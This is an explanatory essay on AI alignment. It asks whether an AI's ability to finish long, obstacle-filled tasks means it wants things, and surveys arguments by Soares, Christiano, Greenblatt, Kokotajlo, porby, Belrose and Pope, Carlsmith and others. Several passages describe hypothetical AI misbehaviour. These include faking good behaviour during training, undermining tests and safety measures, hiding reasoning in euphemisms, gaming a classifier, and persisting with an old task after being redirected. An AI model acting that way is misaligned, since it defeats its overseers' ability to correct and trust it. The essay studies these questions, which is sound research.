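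Soares gives the example of chess, where no program can print a complete list of moves before the game starts because the list would have to cover every reply. In the discussion, one participant suggested that a few pages of well-chosen principles might still let a beginner beat a strong player once. Another doubted it, because chess depends on calculating lines of play and a beginner would do this too slowly even with a perfect book.

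The exchange points to a weakness in the second of Soares's options. A book of principles is a plan that contains a running reasoner, namely its reader. A research plan could likewise tell a team to try six compounds and, if they all fail, to work out why before choosing a seventh. People would do the replanning, so nobody would need to worry about what a second AI wanted. But such a plan can achieve only what people can do with good advice, so Soares's argument is strongest for tasks that need a better reasoner than a person. Soares also allows for exceptions, and thinks a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer.

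In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that searching for a plan that works can be dangerous even if people carry out the plan. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. In Wentworth's view, most of the plans that might work would involve acquiring resources and power, and most ways of doing that would be hostile to human values, which are complicated and easy to leave out. The argument depends on what such a list would contain, which nobody knows.

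### Execution and design

Ngo objected to Wentworth that the argument reads the same if one replaces "cure cancer" with another task. Ngo listed nine tasks, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy, and including writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company. The argument plainly fails for chess, and Ngo guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis too. Ngo asked what makes curing cancer different. One reply was that safety depends on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably prove it, while starting a company is hard and constantly involves other people.

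Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Williams also recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware to help. The actual proof required nothing like that. Although humans dominated the planet long before they could prove the hypothesis, AI has helped prove it without dominating the planet first, which fits Ngo's view that a system can have one of these abilities without the other.

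The proof is much weaker evidence that hard intellectual work requires no steering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different approaches and guided the search to the right setting, and Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end. The account runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Somebody or something kept the search aimed at the hypothesis, and Alpöge credits both partners with moving it forward. Mathematicians also run into surprises, such as a promising lemma that turns out to be false, even though no supplier or rival is involved.

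One reader of Soares's post accepted the argument for carrying out plans, where unexpected events keep getting in the way, but doubted it for design work. An AI might take the specification for a rocket and output a finished design in one go, much as a language model answers a question. Human engineers would build a prototype, discover what the specification had left out, and send back a better one. People would do all the observing and replanning, and the AI would need no target beyond the current specification.

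The same reader attributed to Yudkowsky the reply that good design means anticipating obstacles. An engineer tries an idea, in imagination or on a test stand, sees how it fails, and changes it, which is also steering around obstacles. Design may also need more contact with the world than the objection implies. Barnett and Gillen mention a rocket designer who has to test a supplier's steel and, if it is poor, renegotiate or find another supplier.

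The reply has held up well as a description of how AI does hard design work. Developers have made models better at it largely by training them to reason at length, trying and rejecting approaches, rather than by getting better answers in a single step. But a system can steer persistently toward a design that meets the specification without making any effort to get the rocket built. Cancelling the project would be an obstacle for a system whose job is to get the rocket into orbit, but not for one whose job is to design it, because the design would be no worse.

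Williams suggests that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding is a small task, but nearly all of it is execution, such as responding when guests change their minds or a caterer cancels. If AI remains much better at mathematics than at planning weddings, its success at mathematics will be poor evidence about the persistence Soares had in mind.

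### Whether the last step is a finding

Step 4 follows directly from the definition of behavioral wanting, which any system that reliably finishes long, obstacle-filled tasks will meet.

This conclusion doesn't depend on the first two premises. If somebody wrote out all 95 trillion branches of the plan for the 20-point job, with a good action in every one, a machine that simply looked up each action would reach the target whatever happened, just as a replanning system would. By the behavioral definition, both machines want the outcome equally. To argue that no real system could work like the lookup machine is to make a claim about what goes on inside the system. Soares makes a claim of this kind in passing, writing that it is hard to imagine that a successful long-term planner does not "contain some reasonably strong optimization".

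That claim would be a finding if true, because people can check its consequences. A machine that looks up its actions in a table gets stuck when something happens that isn't in the table, while a system that works out its actions from the target may find another way. Barnett and Gillen explicitly predict that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles in pursuit of a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. How far this prediction extends depends on what counts as the same kind. Getting past one broken tool is much better evidence that an AI can get past another than that it can get past a person who objects to the project.

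The premises also don't imply that the system pursues its target regardless of the consequences. A reviewer of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* points out that an AI could want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, as people do, and that integrity could take priority when the two conflict. Barnett and Gillen agree that constraints are possible but expect simple ones to fail under pressure. For example, an AI that must never state a falsehood can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. They think a robust rule against manipulation would have to refer to outcomes, such as whether the other person's beliefs became less accurate. If so, the best constraints would themselves be outcomes for the system to steer toward.

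The argument establishes that something steers while the task is under way, but not what does the steering. In the 20-point job, a different person could make each of the 20 decisions after reading the same note about the goal. The project would keep returning to its target, and all four steps would hold, even if none of those people cared how it turned out. The project would also stop once the job was done, since the premises don't cover what happens afterward. If the note gave the wrong goal, the project would pursue that one just as reliably.

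## Whether the model or the system around it does the steering

When 20 people take turns running a project from the same note, the note states the target and the people work out how to reach it. Many AI agents work similarly, with a text that states the task and a model that reads it. In the discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that skill at reaching targets is therefore poor evidence of having one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, developed the point, while Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, defended Soares.

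### Asking for X and asking for Y

An AI that is good at identifying which action would produce the most X must know a lot about which actions lead to which results, but it need not prefer X to anything else. Christiano's test is to ask the same system which action would produce the most Y. If its answers still favor X, it wants X in a sense that matters for safety. If it is just as good at identifying actions that produce Y, its skill is in working out consequences, and the goal of producing X came from the question. For example, a model that can plan the fastest delivery route can usually plan the cheapest one too, so the first plan doesn't show that it prefers speed.

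One participant agreed that a system can plan the destruction of the world without wanting it, but thought the system would still have a goal, such as answering Christiano's question. Another argued that people answer questions because it serves their other goals, and that an AI good enough at hard and varied questions would probably have other goals too. Soares already accepts that an AI can pursue X without wanting X in particular. The X-and-Y test can show that a system's skill is not tied to X, but it can't rule out that the system wants something else. Christiano claims only that skill at answering gives no strong reason to think there is a goal behind the answers.

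His second objection concerns the word "want". He thinks the case for danger combines two statements:

1. An AI system that finishes a long task wanted, by definition, to finish it.
2. An AI that wants something will undermine the tests and safety measures that stand in its way.

The first statement is true by definition only if following a prompted goal counts as wanting, and anyone who dislikes a prompted goal can write a new prompt. The second is plausible only for a goal that people cannot set or test. So the two statements don't show that any AI able to finish long tasks will undermine tests, though together they seem to imply it. Christiano says most of the argument's force comes from "equivocating between definitions of want".

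The weak definition also conflicts with Soares's opening observation. Language models in 2023 could already suggest ways around obstacles when asked, and could often carry these out if connected to the right tools. By that definition they already wanted things, so there was no lack of wanting to explain. Christiano thought that people who said chatbots had turned out not to want things meant that the models showed no preferences about their own training and no preferences that stayed the same over time.

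A participant suggested that the two statements are connected because a system that can get around real-world obstacles while pursuing X should also be able to get around people's control measures while pursuing X. This is a reasonable argument about ability, though the participant did not fully accept it as an argument about language models. It leaves open whether the system would treat a control measure as an obstacle or as part of the job.

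### Where an agent loop keeps the target

Take Agent A, whose job was to add up March's sales and save the total in a finance folder. Its loop runs as follows.

1. **Instructions.** The scaffold puts together a text containing the developer's general guidance and the request for March's total. The target is a sentence in a file, which anyone with access can read and edit.
2. **Model call.** The scaffold sends this text to the model. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, are the same for this customer as for one who wants a poem, so they do not contain this particular job. The model's internal activity must represent the target somehow while it computes a reply, but that activity ends with the call.
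3. **Action.** The model outputs a command to download the March file, and the scaffold runs it. Many different jobs could begin with the same command, so it reveals little about the target.
4. **Observation.** The download tool returns an error message, which does not mention a sales total.
5. **Next call.** The scaffold adds the command and the error to the earlier text and sends everything to the model again. The original request is still there, so the model looks for another way to fulfill it and finds the backup copy.

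From outside, the fifth step looks like determination. Steering requires both the scaffold, which provides consistency by sending the same request every time, and the model, which generates the idea of looking for a backup.

A tester could check where the target is stored by changing the request between two calls. If the agent switches to the new job, the target was stored in the request. If it keeps looking for sales figures, the target is also stored somewhere else, perhaps in its saved notes or in the weights.

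The notes matter more as jobs get longer. When the record becomes too long for the model to take in at once, many scaffolds have the model summarize it and continue from the summary. People can still read the target, but some of it may be in the model's words, and a careless summary can change the job.

The weights also contain dispositions that apply across all jobs. Training has made the model likely to treat a request as work to do, to keep going after an error and to stop when the work is finished. Without these dispositions, the model would not act on the request. Christiano and Soares could agree on all this and still disagree about whether the dispositions amount to a goal.

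The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini based an optimistic argument on agents of this kind. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose developers gave each character a written backstory with an occupation, relationships and goals. A program recorded each character's observations as text and prompted GPT-3.5-turbo, the language model behind all the characters, to decide which memories mattered, what general lessons to draw from them and what the character should do next. One character, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for their votes, and an observer could read his reasons in the files.

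Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that agents like these should reduce estimates of the chance of catastrophe from loss of control over human-level AI by about a factor of ten. That is a large reduction to base on readable files, and it holds only if the files contain all the goals that matter and developers keep building powerful agents this way.

### The short-sighted employee

Greenblatt compares the scaffold to a manager. Suppose a manager cares about the result of a six-month project, while an employee cares only about doing today's work well. Each morning the manager checks the project's progress and assigns the next piece. Together they work around obstacles for six months, although the employee never plans beyond the current day. Greenblatt argues that a language-model agent could plausibly work like this and reach long-term goals without the kind of wanting that arguments about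 AI risk depend on. People design the prompts and the scaffold, so they understand how these redirect the model, and they can read the model's intermediate goals in its written reasoning.

Soares claims that an oracle asked only for the next move is really directing the project. Greenblatt replies that the oracle may want only to give a good response each time, and that some training methods, such as having a person rate each hour of its work, make this more likely.

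The comparison fits some scaffolds better than others. In a simple loop, the software doesn't track the project's progress. It sends the same request with a longer record attached, and the model decides what to do next. LongHorizon-Harness has a manager that assigns subtasks, but the manager is the same model as the worker with a different prompt. So the model often does the manager's thinking as well as the employee's. Greenblatt's argument can still hold, because one can judge well which step serves a goal without sharing the goal, as lawyers do for their clients. But the argument then depends on what the model is like, so inspecting the scaffold is no longer enough to assess it.

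Greenblatt thinks many corporations also achieve long-run goals that the people doing the work don't hold. Another participant objected that people at every level of a corporation want things. Employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses, and companies create strong incentives to keep it that way.

The objection is correct, but the wants it identifies differ from the corporation's goal. A car company can spend years developing an engine while its accountants mainly want a promotion and a short commute. Still, an employee who wants to please the boss has a goal that lasts from one assignment to the next. That goal serves the company only as long as the boss can tell good work from bad. If a model does its part in the loop because of a similar desire, a new prompt will change its assignment but not the desire.

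Greenblatt conceded that his argument would fail if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from that training, rather than from imitating people or from human-designed scaffolding. One participant thought this was likely, because anyone willing to train agents that way would gain so much. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano had called language-model agents an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because people can understand the parts and what passes between them. A commenter on the post expected developers to do more end-to-end reinforcement learning instead, which would build the agency into the model.

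The commenter's forecast has proved more accurate, given how much developers now rely on reinforcement learning. Greenblatt's argument therefore describes the agents of 2023 better than those of 2026. The change doesn't show that newer models have standing goals. Training a model on thousands of jobs with different instructions, and rewarding it for following them, may make it easier to redirect. But developers didn't design the resulting behavior by hand, so they can no longer rule out a standing goal by pointing to the design.

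### Goal agnosticism

*FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, by a writer who posts as porby, tries to define more exactly what it would mean for a model to have no goals of its own. It calls a system goal agnostic if the system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world and there is almost no chance that a random sample of its behavior would contain a powerful optimizer that resists correction. Porby also suggested these two conditions for the most tool-like systems. A calculator easily meets both. It answers 12 when someone enters 7 + 5, and does nothing to get people to ask questions whose answer is 12.

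The first condition is not enough by itself. The *FAQ* describes a device containing two programs and a switch that selects between them. One program does nothing, and the other, DevilBot, tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. The device as a whole has no unconditional preferences, because what it pursues depends on the switch, but it is still dangerous. It fails the second condition, since a random setting of the switch starts DevilBot half the time. In a language model, the whole prompt acts as the switch, and it has so many possible settings that a random one would almost never produce a DevilBot, though someone could deliberately search for one that does.

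porby argues that ordinary language-model training tends to produce this property. Suppose a model learns to predict the moves of two players, one playing chess and the other playing antichess, in which the aim is to lose. If a preference for losing pieces leaks into the chess games, the model predicts those moves badly and training weakens the leak. The preference survives only in the antichess games. With millions of writers, programs and kinds of data to predict, hardly any preference could be useful everywhere, so the model's preferences all become conditional on the text in front of it.

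People can still build a goal-pursuing system on top of such a model. With the right prompt, the model will play strong chess, and the player it imitates can be described as having preferences about the board. porby accepts that this player is not goal agnostic, even if the model producing it is. So anyone who asks whether "the AI" wants something needs to say whether they mean the model or the whole system.

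In the discussion of the *FAQ*, a reader asked whether porby would be goal agnostic as a digital brain whose boss restarted it whenever its preferences won out over the boss's. porby said no, because the boss would only be overriding the preferences, which would still exist. Greenblatt's manager could likewise override a model's goals without removing them. As long as the redirection succeeds, a scaffold that constantly redirects a model with its own goals could produce the same work as one that directs a model without goals.

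The *FAQ* grants that goal agnosticism is somewhat fragile, because competition favors systems that pursue goals and small increases in agency are often useful. porby's main counterargument is that a powerful optimizer with a badly specified goal tends to do something its owner didn't want, which makes it a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

The type of training matters too. Ordinary prediction training scores each word separately, so a model gains nothing by writing a dull sentence that makes the next one easier to predict. If training rewarded the total number of correct predictions in a whole passage, writing that dull sentence would raise the model's score. porby's other example is a simulated two-legged body that gets 100 points for reaching a distant position and nothing otherwise. It might learn to walk, flop along the ground or exploit a bug that launches it sideways. Rewarding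 only a distant result doesn't determine the method, and porby thinks it doesn't determine what the system learns to value either.

porby suspected that the chatbots of 2023 had moved only slightly away from the ideal, and named heavy reinforcement learning with distant rewards as a way to lose it. Developers now use a good deal of outcome-based training for agents. Goal agnosticism may therefore be a fair description of a language model that has only learned to predict text, and a poor one of the agents that companies now build from it.

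### A readable want is still a want

Kokotajlo accepted much of what Christiano and Greenblatt said about language-model agents but denied that it contradicted Soares. He argued that an AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want, in a way people can see and control, would be "super safe" but would still want things. He pointed out that Soares's title links long tasks to wanting, not to "hidden uncontrollable wanting". Kokotajlo thought the models of 2023 already wanted things to some degree when they were put to work with a prompt and scaffold, and that later systems would want things more strongly.

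He therefore proposed first settling whether ability at long tasks comes with wanting, and then asking whether the wants will stay visible and controllable as AI becomes more capable. Defining a "want" as something people can't control would confuse the two questions. Kokotajlo was worried about the second. He had spent months studying what might happen once a model's written reasoning stopped accurately reflecting its thinking, for instance if the model learned to use euphemisms when considering whether its aims matched its developers'.

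This defends the title well, but the post less well. If prompted goals count as wants, Soares's claim that success without wanting would be extremely surprising gives a worried person little information, and the post's ending about shutdown needs further support. Christiano said that, on Kokotajlo's reading, he would rather show people examples of language-model agents achieving goals and tell them that these agents already want things, that they are becoming more competent, and that this would be increasingly frightening if their wants conflicted with people's. Kokotajlo replied that he had been giving almost exactly this pitch.

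By then Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less about AI than about what Soares had meant. They also emphasized different safeguards. Christiano stressed that people can change a prompted goal, and Kokotajlo that they can read it. An agent can have one of these safeguards without the other. Agent B's target was easy to read but hard to change, and it went on filing sales totals when asked for something else. Another agent might switch jobs whenever someone asked, while pursuing a further aim that no file recorded.

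### What a competent agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses.

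They define an agent as a rule that takes two inputs, the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. They define a world model as the probability of each next situation after each action.

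The proof derives these probabilities from the agent's choices when it is given either-or goals. In an invented example, pulling a lever sometimes opens a hatch, and a tester wants to know how often. The tester asks the agent either to press a green button and then get at most 6 openings in 10 pulls, or to press a blue button and then get more than 6. A perfect agent presses the button for the likelier result. If it presses blue when the limit is 6 but green when the limit is 7, the hatch must open roughly 65% to 74% of the time. The tester learns this without touching the lever or looking inside the agent. If the goal covers 100 pulls instead of 10, the range narrows to about one percentage point.

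For imperfect agents, the theorem limits the error in each recovered probability:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

- P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next situation, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices.
- n is the maximum depth of the goals, which must be greater than 1.
- δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best one could.

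If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 11 percentage points for goals of depth 51 and about 3 points for depth 501. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, the error is still at most 10 points at depth 501. Even agents that often fail at long goals therefore need accurate knowledge.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

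The theorem supports part of Christiano's argument because it treats the goal as an input and requires the agent to do well at many different goals. A system that pursued its favorite goal regardless of what it was asked to do would fail at most of them, so the theorem would not apply to it. The proof takes the goal as given and shows how to recover the agent's knowledge of the world. Recovering a goal from behavior is a different problem, which requires the observer to already know the environment.

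The result by Richens and colleagues doesn't show that competent agents lack standing goals. A system could satisfy all the conditions if it obeyed every instruction because obedience served some further aim. So could a system that finished each assigned task and then did something nobody had asked for, because the definition of success covers only the task. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can in principle be used to find effective actions for any well-defined objective, which would include a harmful one.

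The conditions are also simpler than those of real work. The environment has a finite number of situations, the agent can see everything relevant, and it can always get from any situation to any other. By contrast, a company that has insulted its only supplier may not be able to restore the relationship. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment.

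Richens and colleagues also prove that a myopic agent, one that pursues only outcomes that follow immediately from its first action, can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Greenblatt's short-sighted employee can still need a world model, because an employee who cares only about giving a good answer today may have to work out which step would best advance a six-month project. In these theorems, the agent is the model and scaffold together, so if that agent is competent at long goals, the knowledge must be somewhere in it. When the scaffold is only a loop that resends the instructions, most of that knowledge has to be in the model, however little the model cares about what happens in six months.

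## Whether context-bound heuristics can finish a long task

An agent that is good at achieving long-term goals must contain a lot of knowledge about how to reach them, but that knowledge could consist of many separate rules. On this view, a trained model is a large collection of context-bound heuristics, each active only in situations like the ones in which the model learned it. People who watch the model call the combined effect a goal because that is quicker than listing the rules.

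### Goals as causes and goals as summaries

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is just a way of categorizing patterns of behavior. They contrast it with goal realism, the view that an AI has a goal that fundamentally explains its behavior. On their account, the AI has learned "a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", which people may or may not choose to sum up as a goal. Even if the AI came to describe itself as having a goal, the behavior would have come first.

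Belrose and Pope draw the distinction to attack one argument for expecting AI systems to deceive their developers. According to that argument, many more goals would give an AI a reason to fake good behavior during training than would make it behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a faker. They reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn addition. Almost all functions that fit 992 training problems in four-digit addition get most other sums wrong, yet networks trained on those problems generalize to new ones.

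Belrose and Pope also use the example of a frog that snaps at flies to argue against goal realism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that if most of the small black dots in a frog's world are flies, natural selection cannot favor frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Belrose and Pope answer that it doesn't need to, because a frog that behaves the right way in every situation it is likely to meet is, for practical purposes, aimed at the right thing.

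The phrase "likely to meet" is the weak point in that answer for long tasks, because unforeseen obstacles create situations that nobody thought likely. A participant in the discussion of the essay cites a small-scale example, a 2023 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The AI learned to go right and kept going right when they moved the coin. Varying the coin's position in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. So a little variety in training can replace a narrow rule with a more useful one, but only if developers think to vary the right thing.

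Soares could accept goal reductionism, because he defines wanting by behavior and makes no claim about what causes that behavior. A goal realist expects a system's behavior in a strange situation to keep serving its goal, whereas a reductionist expects it to depend on which heuristics the situation triggers. One reader of the essay agreed with its main point but called the attempt to do away with goals "terrible greedy reductionism". A room's temperature is nothing more than the motion of molecules, but you can still use it to decide whether to bring a coat. Similarly, a goal made of heuristics might be just as useful for predicting what a system will do next.

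### Why a separate goal component is costly

Goal realism is most plausible for a system with what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a "goal slot". In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of a longer report on AI deception, he imagines a system in which one part specifies the goal and another works out how to achieve it. Changing the goal in the slot would smoothly redirect the rest of the system.

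Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) that there is little reason for training to produce such a system. The fully separated design has a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks those consequences, and a planner that uses both to choose a plan. Engineers could replace any of the three separately. But the system must plan at every step, which takes an enormous amount of computation, and must store information that is useless for its current goal in case another goal requires it. It also cannot use shortcuts that work for only one goal.

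Many systems trained by reinforcement learning avoid the computation that planning requires by learning directly which action to take in each situation. Millidge describes this as amortizing the planning, which means doing the computation once during training instead of every time the system acts. The resulting policy can be very good at the goal it was trained for but very bad at any other. Similarly, a courier who drives the same route every day can learn it turn by turn, but would need a map of the whole city and have to work out a route for every delivery if they could be sent anywhere.

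Belrose and Pope quote Millidge at length and conclude that future AI systems probably won't have a separate goal slot. But they omit a sentence in which Millidge says the question is how generality trades off against specialization at a given level of capability. Millidge recommends the specialized design for an agent with one task or a few similar ones. Developers now train agents on thousands of different jobs and expect them to take up a new one whenever the instructions change, so they are more like the courier with the map. Their training rewards at least some separation between the instruction and the ability to carry it out.

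That separation may still be incomplete. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages so that he can donate them to animal-welfare causes, while Fred enjoys doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will keep interfering with his work. If an AI's skills and values are mixed together like this, it won't automatically apply all of its skill to a new goal.

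### The hospital planner

Even a system that contains an explicit objective might not pursue it in the world. Belrose and Pope illustrate this with an imaginary system for planning operations in a hospital. It uses a language model to generate several plans. A classifier trained on past cases then estimates how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score.

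Internally, the system searches for the plan least likely to cause a lawsuit. But if N is 10, it just picks the most cautious of 10 ordinary plans, and its choice depends far more on what the language model tends to suggest than on the classifier. If N is enormous, the search will find plans that fool the classifier, such as one that tells the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to select a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling all surgery. The classifier has learned simple features that distinguish safe plans from risky ones in old records, and frequent mentions of cleaning fit those features better than blackmail does.

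They anticipate the objection that a real AI's internal search would be more sophisticated than drawing N plans at random and picking one. They answer that any such search would still use scores from an internal classifier to select among computations, so the same thing would happen.

The example shows that finding an objective inside a system isn't enough to establish what the system is aiming at. It is weaker evidence about long tasks, because the planner chooses once and never learns what happened, so it can't steer. With a very large N it also fails at the hospital's job, since nobody gets an operation, whereas Soares's argument concerns systems that succeed. A planner that kept producing good operations in unfamiliar circumstances would need a score that it couldn't game so easily, and the better the score tracked real results, the more the system's behavior would resemble the pursuit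 of those results.

### How simple rules can look like pursuit

Suppose someone asks an agent to write a program that converts old customer records to a new format, and the agent has only the following rules.

- If there is a request and no program, write a first version.
- If the program has just changed, run the tests.
- If a test failed, read the error and change the line it names.
- If a tool is missing, find another that does the same thing.
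- If every test passes, hand over the program.

The agent writes a version and runs the tests, which fail because the tool for reading dates isn't installed. It finds another tool and changes the program to use it. That sets off the second rule, so it runs the tests again, and one fails on a customer born on 29 February. The agent reads the error, corrects the line and runs the tests once more. They all pass, and it hands over the program.

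None of the agent's rules refers to a working program, though an observer would say that the agent wanted one and overcame two obstacles to get it. Each rule creates the conditions that trigger the next, and the tests keep the sequence heading toward a program that works. If one of the tests is wrong, the agent will adjust the program until it is wrong in the same way. A system aiming for correct customer records might notice the mistake.

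### How much the rules must cover

A collection of rules fails when it meets an obstacle that none of them fits. Suppose a job involves 100 obstacles, the rules handle 99% of obstacles, and a single unhandled one ends the job. If the misses are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To finish 90% of the time, the rules would have to handle about 99.9% of obstacles.

Handling the last few percent of obstacles may take a very large number of rules. In an invented example, there are a million kinds of obstacle, each needing its own rule. The second most common kind arises half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The agent learns the rules for the most common kinds first.

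| Share of obstacles handled | Rules needed | Chance of meeting no unhandled obstacle in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | almost zero |
| 90% | 237,000 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 866,000 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 986,000 | 90% |

The first 750 rules do as much good as the next 999,250. Real rules can do better, because one rule often covers many kinds of obstacle, as Chapman's block-stacking program showed. Real misses also tend to cluster. If most of the unfamiliar obstacles belong to a few unusual jobs, the agent will repeatedly fail those jobs but finish more of the others than the table suggests.

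Something else has to deal with the obstacles that the rules don't cover. It could be a person, a scaffold that starts the job again, or a general ability in the model to work out from the instruction what to do next. If the model has such an ability and it solves 90% of these obstacles, the share of all obstacles handled rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of finishing the job rises from 37% to 90%. Most of the model's successes on such jobs would then depend on this ability, even though the model would use it on only about one obstacle in a hundred. Someone reading the model's record might reasonably conclude that it ran almost entirely on habit.

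### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Soares's supporters can therefore reply that rules handle new situations worst, and long tasks are full of them. Carlsmith makes a version of this reply but concedes a lot to the other side. He calls goal-directedness "clean" when a system has a goal slot and a separate engine for pursuing goals, and "messy" when its apparent goals emerge from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires. In a messy system, it may be impossible to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills. He considers this a spectrum and suspects that people are somewhere in the middle.

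People are at the clean end when given an unfamiliar task. You can describe almost any job to someone who has never done it, and they can reason about how to do it, often well enough to do it decently on the first attempt. Carlsmith infers that people have some kind of reasoning engine they can apply to new purposes, and expects AI systems that match people on diverse tasks to have one too.

People do much of what they do without reasoning toward a goal. Someone who doesn't want a cookie may walk past the jar and take one without thinking. Chief executives rely on gut instinct, and many people are honest as a policy, without calculating whether honesty serves their ends each time. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same rules might lose money on cryptocurrency. Carlsmith thinks varied environments favor explicit reasoning,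 while pressure to work quickly in a limited range of environments favors rules suited to those environments. Every mind has limited resources and experience, so he expects even somewhat superhuman AI to remain messy to some extent.

A week-long software project creates both pressures. Most of its steps are routine, and reasoning from first principles about each one would be slow and expensive. But some steps are new, so an agent will likely follow rules for most of the project and reason about how to fulfill the instruction when no rule applies.

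Carlsmith also says that a task may require less goal-directedness than deception does. His example is AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It is plausibly goal-directed to some extent, because it adapts to its opponents in ways that reliably lead to victory, but it is brittle in other respects. It would need to be much more goal-directed to play well as part of a secret long-term plan to gain power. More flexible work, such as scientific research, would require more goal-directedness than StarCraft, but perhaps still less than deception. However, Carlsmith warns that messiness does not guarantee safety, since people are messy and still seek power.

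### Whether "find a way around" is one more rule

The agent with five rules would become far more capable with a sixth: if anything blocks the instruction, find a way around it. Like the others, this rule pairs a condition with a response, so a goal reductionist could count it as a heuristic. Soares could reply that a system with this rule keeps returning to its target despite obstacles, which is what he means by wanting. If both descriptions are legitimate, the two no longer disagree about this system.

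The sixth rule is broader than the others. "If a tool is missing" describes a recognizable situation with a standard remedy, but "If anything blocks the instruction" could describe any situation. To find a way around the block, the system has to know what the instruction was for and work out what would still achieve it. The rule therefore isn't context-bound in any useful sense. Anyone who still calls it a heuristic has given up the claim that made the view interesting, that the system is competent only in familiar situations.

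A tester could look for the difference by choosing obstacles that people find equally hard, some common in the training data and others invented for the test. A system that relies on narrow rules should do much worse on the invented ones, while a system with the sixth rule should do about as well on both. This is difficult in practice because developers train models on so much text that outsiders can rarely be sure an obstacle is new. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that their view doesn't settle the matter in advance, and they list as major open questions which patterns of behavior gain influence in unfamiliar situations and how those patterns affect what a language-model agent does over long periods.

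Even the sixth rule depends on an instruction. It produces a prompted goal that can be very persistent during a job but has nothing to act on once the job is over. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post similarly compared many human goals to businesses in a healthy economy. A business that makes apple pies forms when pies will sell for more than the apples and labor cost, and it closes when they no longer do. The economy has no mechanism for keeping that business open forever. The participant's desire to get outdoors every day seemed to work the same way, lasting as long as it brought some benefit, with no built-in resistance to change.

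Another participant objected that this confuses means with ends. People who start pie businesses mostly want money, status or a way to provide for their families, and those wants last much longer than any business. The first participant agreed that some goals are stable, such as wanting food and warmth, but thought many others can't be classed as either means or ends. A Go player's taste for elegant moves feels valuable for its own sake, yet it changes as the player learns which moves win. The first participant guessed, without much confidence, that AI systems might be more likely to develop tastes like this than fixed goals.

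The comparison helps explain how a system could pursue a goal persistently without trying to hold on to it. A pie business may survive a failed harvest, a broken oven and the loss of its best baker, and still close without a struggle when people stop buying pies. If an agent's goals are like that, finishing a long task is good evidence that it had a goal throughout the task, but poor evidence that it has any goal that will last beyond it.

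### Turner's prediction about novels

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, was the critic who made the dated prediction about AI novels. Turner expected AI to manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without general goals that persist across situations. Turner predicted that by 1 December 2025, AI novels would be at least competitive with random bookstore novels. The judges could be people who didn't know which was which, or language models that agreed with people at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. Turner also predicted that AI as tool-like as GPT-4 could write such novels.

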